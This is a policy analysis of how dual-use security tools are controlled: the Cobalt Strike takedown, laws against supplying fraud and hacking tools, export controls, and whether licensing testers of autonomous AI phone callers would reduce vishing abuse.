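Cobalt Strike is the best-known example of a dual-use tool that its seller has tried to keep away from criminals. The software imitates an intruder who has already entered a network. It runs a small program on one of the client's computers, through which the tester can send commands and try to reach other machines. Fortra, the seller, vets its customers, but criminals used "cracked" copies of older versions, altered to run without a valid licence.

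In 2023 Fortra went to court with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share information about attacks. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes the operation as broader than the company's usual attempts to disrupt one malware family, because it targeted every illegal copy of a legitimate product, Fortra's Cobalt Strike. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, the court order allowed the three organisations to notify internet providers and emergency response teams, which helped take the criminals' servers offline.

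Police then joined in. Operation Morpheus, a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency, ended in July 2024 with coordinated action against servers running unauthorised copies. Investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 (86%).

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" fell by 80% over two years and that the partners seized more than 200 malicious domains. Removing a copy after its discovery now takes less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

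The 80% figure comes from Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike. TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign* names the two Fortra employees who published it. They don't say how many copies there were at the start and end, or how they counted them. Press reports that repeat the figure attribute it to Fortra, so they don't confirm it independently. Fortra's later announcements, up to *Cobalt Strike Infrastructure Changes* in November 2026, include no newer figure.

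The method matters because faster removal can lower the count even if criminals set up just as many copies. If criminals start *a* new servers a week and each stays online for *w* weeks, the number online at any time is about

*N* = *a* × *w*

If criminals start 100 servers a week and each lasts five weeks, about 500 are online at once. Cutting each server's lifetime to one week would reduce that to about 100, a fall of 80%, with no change in the number of new servers. Nobody outside Fortra can tell how much of the reported fall came from shorter lifetimes. Shorter lifetimes would still be useful, since a server that goes offline sooner has less time to do harm.

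Crime may also have fallen less than the number of cracked copies, because attackers can switch to other tools. The campaign is good evidence that a determined seller, with help from courts and the police, can make its own product harder to abuse. It does little to support customer vetting, because the abuse came from people using cracked copies, who had never been vetted.

An autonomous caller that runs only on the seller's servers would be easier to control than Cobalt Strike, because customers never receive a copy to crack. But once a developer publishes a caller such as GhostLine, nobody has a customer list to check. The Cobalt Strike case also relied partly on copyright, which would not help against a gang that writes its own caller from ordinary components, because the gang would not be copying anyone's product.

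Phone companies could still borrow the method used to remove cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) attributes the faster removals largely to automated checks and notices to hosting companies. Phone companies would have to act more quickly, because an autonomous caller can reach many people in one night.

### Laws against making or supplying tools

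Most countries do not license attack tools but punish people who make or supply them for crime. In most of the UK, the Fraud Act 2006 sets a maximum of ten years in prison for anyone who makes or supplies an article, including a computer program, knowing that it is designed for fraud or intending it to be used for fraud. Possessing an article for use in fraud carries up to five years.

These offences fit CallFlow well because its standard pretext is a fictitious bank employee. GhostLine's developer would point to the tool's stated purpose of authorised testing, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the developer knew or intended.

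The Computer Misuse Act sets a lower bar for convicting suppliers. They need only believe that an article is likely to be used for an offence under the act, such as logging in with a stolen password. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Someone who offers a password-seeking caller to every visitor to a website might find it hard to deny that belief. Under their guidance, British prosecutors consider whether a tool has wide legitimate use and reaches its users through legitimate channels, so a developer who vets users should have a better defence than one who relies on a notice.

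Section 202c of Germany's criminal code punishes preparing to spy on or intercept data with up to two years in prison. It covers making or distributing a program whose purpose is such a crime, and obtaining passwords in preparation for one. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2009 that a dual-use tool does not fall under the section just because criminals can use it. A fraudster who gets a login by phone could still break this law using lawful software. A tester who has the client's permission is not preparing a crime.

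Export controls are poorly suited to autonomous callers. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of mostly Western countries that coordinates controls on weapons and dual-use goods, extended its controls to products for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software". This means software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections and then extracts data or changes how programs run. A caller that persuades an employee to read out a password falls outside this definition because it manipulates the employee rather than the device. It could fall under the controls if the seller bundled it with malicious software that the victim installs.

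The controls also generally exclude software that is already public, so a company may need a licence to sell a controlled tool to one foreign client, while a developer who publishes similar code may not.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

No government appears to have proposed a licence for autonomous callers. The nearest British proposal is in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, which proposed banning the possession or supply of SIM farms without a good reason. SIM farms are devices that hold many SIM cards and can send messages or make calls in bulk. The bill would also let ministers extend the ban to other technologies that carry a significant risk of being used for fraud. Ministers could conceivably use that power to ban autonomous fraud callers, and a signed order from a client would be an obvious good reason to have one.

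A US bill from November 2025, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI. It would apply to a criminal who uses an autonomous caller, but it would not license testers or specify what they may do.

Chambers reports that in December 2025 the British government confirmed plans to give people who do legitimate vulnerability research a defence under the Computer Misuse Act. The defence could protect someone who examines a platform's software without permission. It would not obviously cover deceiving a receptionist, which the act does not regulate.

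### Whether licensing would reduce abuse

Supporters can argue that a licence makes testers accountable. A firm that might lose its business has a reason to check its call list, and a regulator can act on a pattern of complaints that no single client would notice. But a licence that protects only the client's interests won't address much of the harm in a phone test. Singapore's licence would need to add call records and a way for recipients to complain.

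Licensing could also help honest testers pass providers' checks. A voice-agent platform could look up a firm on Singapore's public list instead of judging its certificates and references much as AI companies now do in their verified-user programmes. The platform would still have to confirm the client's permission and the phone numbers to be called, because a licence shows only that a firm may sell tests. Foreign testers would have trouble unless platforms accepted licences from several countries.

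The argument that licensing makes prosecution easier depends on how the offence is written. Proving that someone lacked a licence is simpler than proving that they intended to defraud. But Singapore's offence applies to people who sell tests to others, so it doesn't cover a fraudster who phones victims for himself. To cover him, the law would have to ban running a deceptive autonomous caller without registered permission. That ban would also catch an honest company that forgot to register, so the law would need a lighter penalty for mistakes.

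Opponents point out that criminals will not apply for licences, so licensing testers is unlikely to stop organised vishing. ATHR's customers already risk prison for fraud, and an extra charge for working without a licence would hardly deter them. Licences are still useful for exposing people who falsely tell a platform or the police that they are testers, because anyone can check the claim against a register.

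There is no direct evidence that licensing has reduced abuse. Singapore, Malaysia and Ghana do not appear to have published figures on misconduct by testers before and after licensing began. Ghana's 145 approvals count successful applicants, and Fortra's figures concern pirated software. Research on other occupations gives some reason for doubt. The White House's *Occupational Licensing* (2015) found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies, and with higher prices in nine of 11. Most of those studies concerned work such as dentistry, where customers can judge at least some of the result. Call recipients don't choose their tester, so the case for public oversight is stronger for phone testing, even if its effect is unknown.

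Cost is a more immediate problem for small firms. In 2022 Singapore charged S$500 for an individual's two-year licence and S$1,000 for a firm's. A firm that carries out four tests in that time pays S$250 per test, compared with S$2.50 for one that carries out 400. The fee is small compared with the cost of a skilled tester, but the new security certificate adds work. Small firms asked the agency to accept an "Independent Assurance Pack" based on checks they already undergo. The agency promised to study alternatives but kept the deadline, arguing that every licensee needs a minimum level of security. That argument is fair for firms that store clients' passwords, but a tester who keeps no recordings or logins has much less to protect.

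Vague licensing standards could let regulators exclude people for bad reasons. APDIGH's *Accreditation Regime Restricts Cybersecurity Market Entry* criticises a proposed amendment to Ghana's law for giving the authority wide power over accreditation without explicit standards or a way to appeal. The amendment would also penalise clients who hire unaccredited professionals. Singapore lets refused applicants appeal to a minister, although an independent tribunal would be a better safeguard.

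Licensing can also deter research. In 2015 HP withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo for finding flaws in phones, because the new export controls were legally complex. The Wassenaar countries later exempted the sharing of information to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. Singapore avoided much of this problem by not requiring a licence for unpaid work, and the agency doesn't expect its confidentiality condition to affect responsible disclosure. A similar exemption for autonomous callers would have to be narrower, because an unpaid caller can deceive a stranger as easily as a paid one. It could cover experiments on people who have agreed to take part, while unsolicited calls would stay under the ordinary rules.
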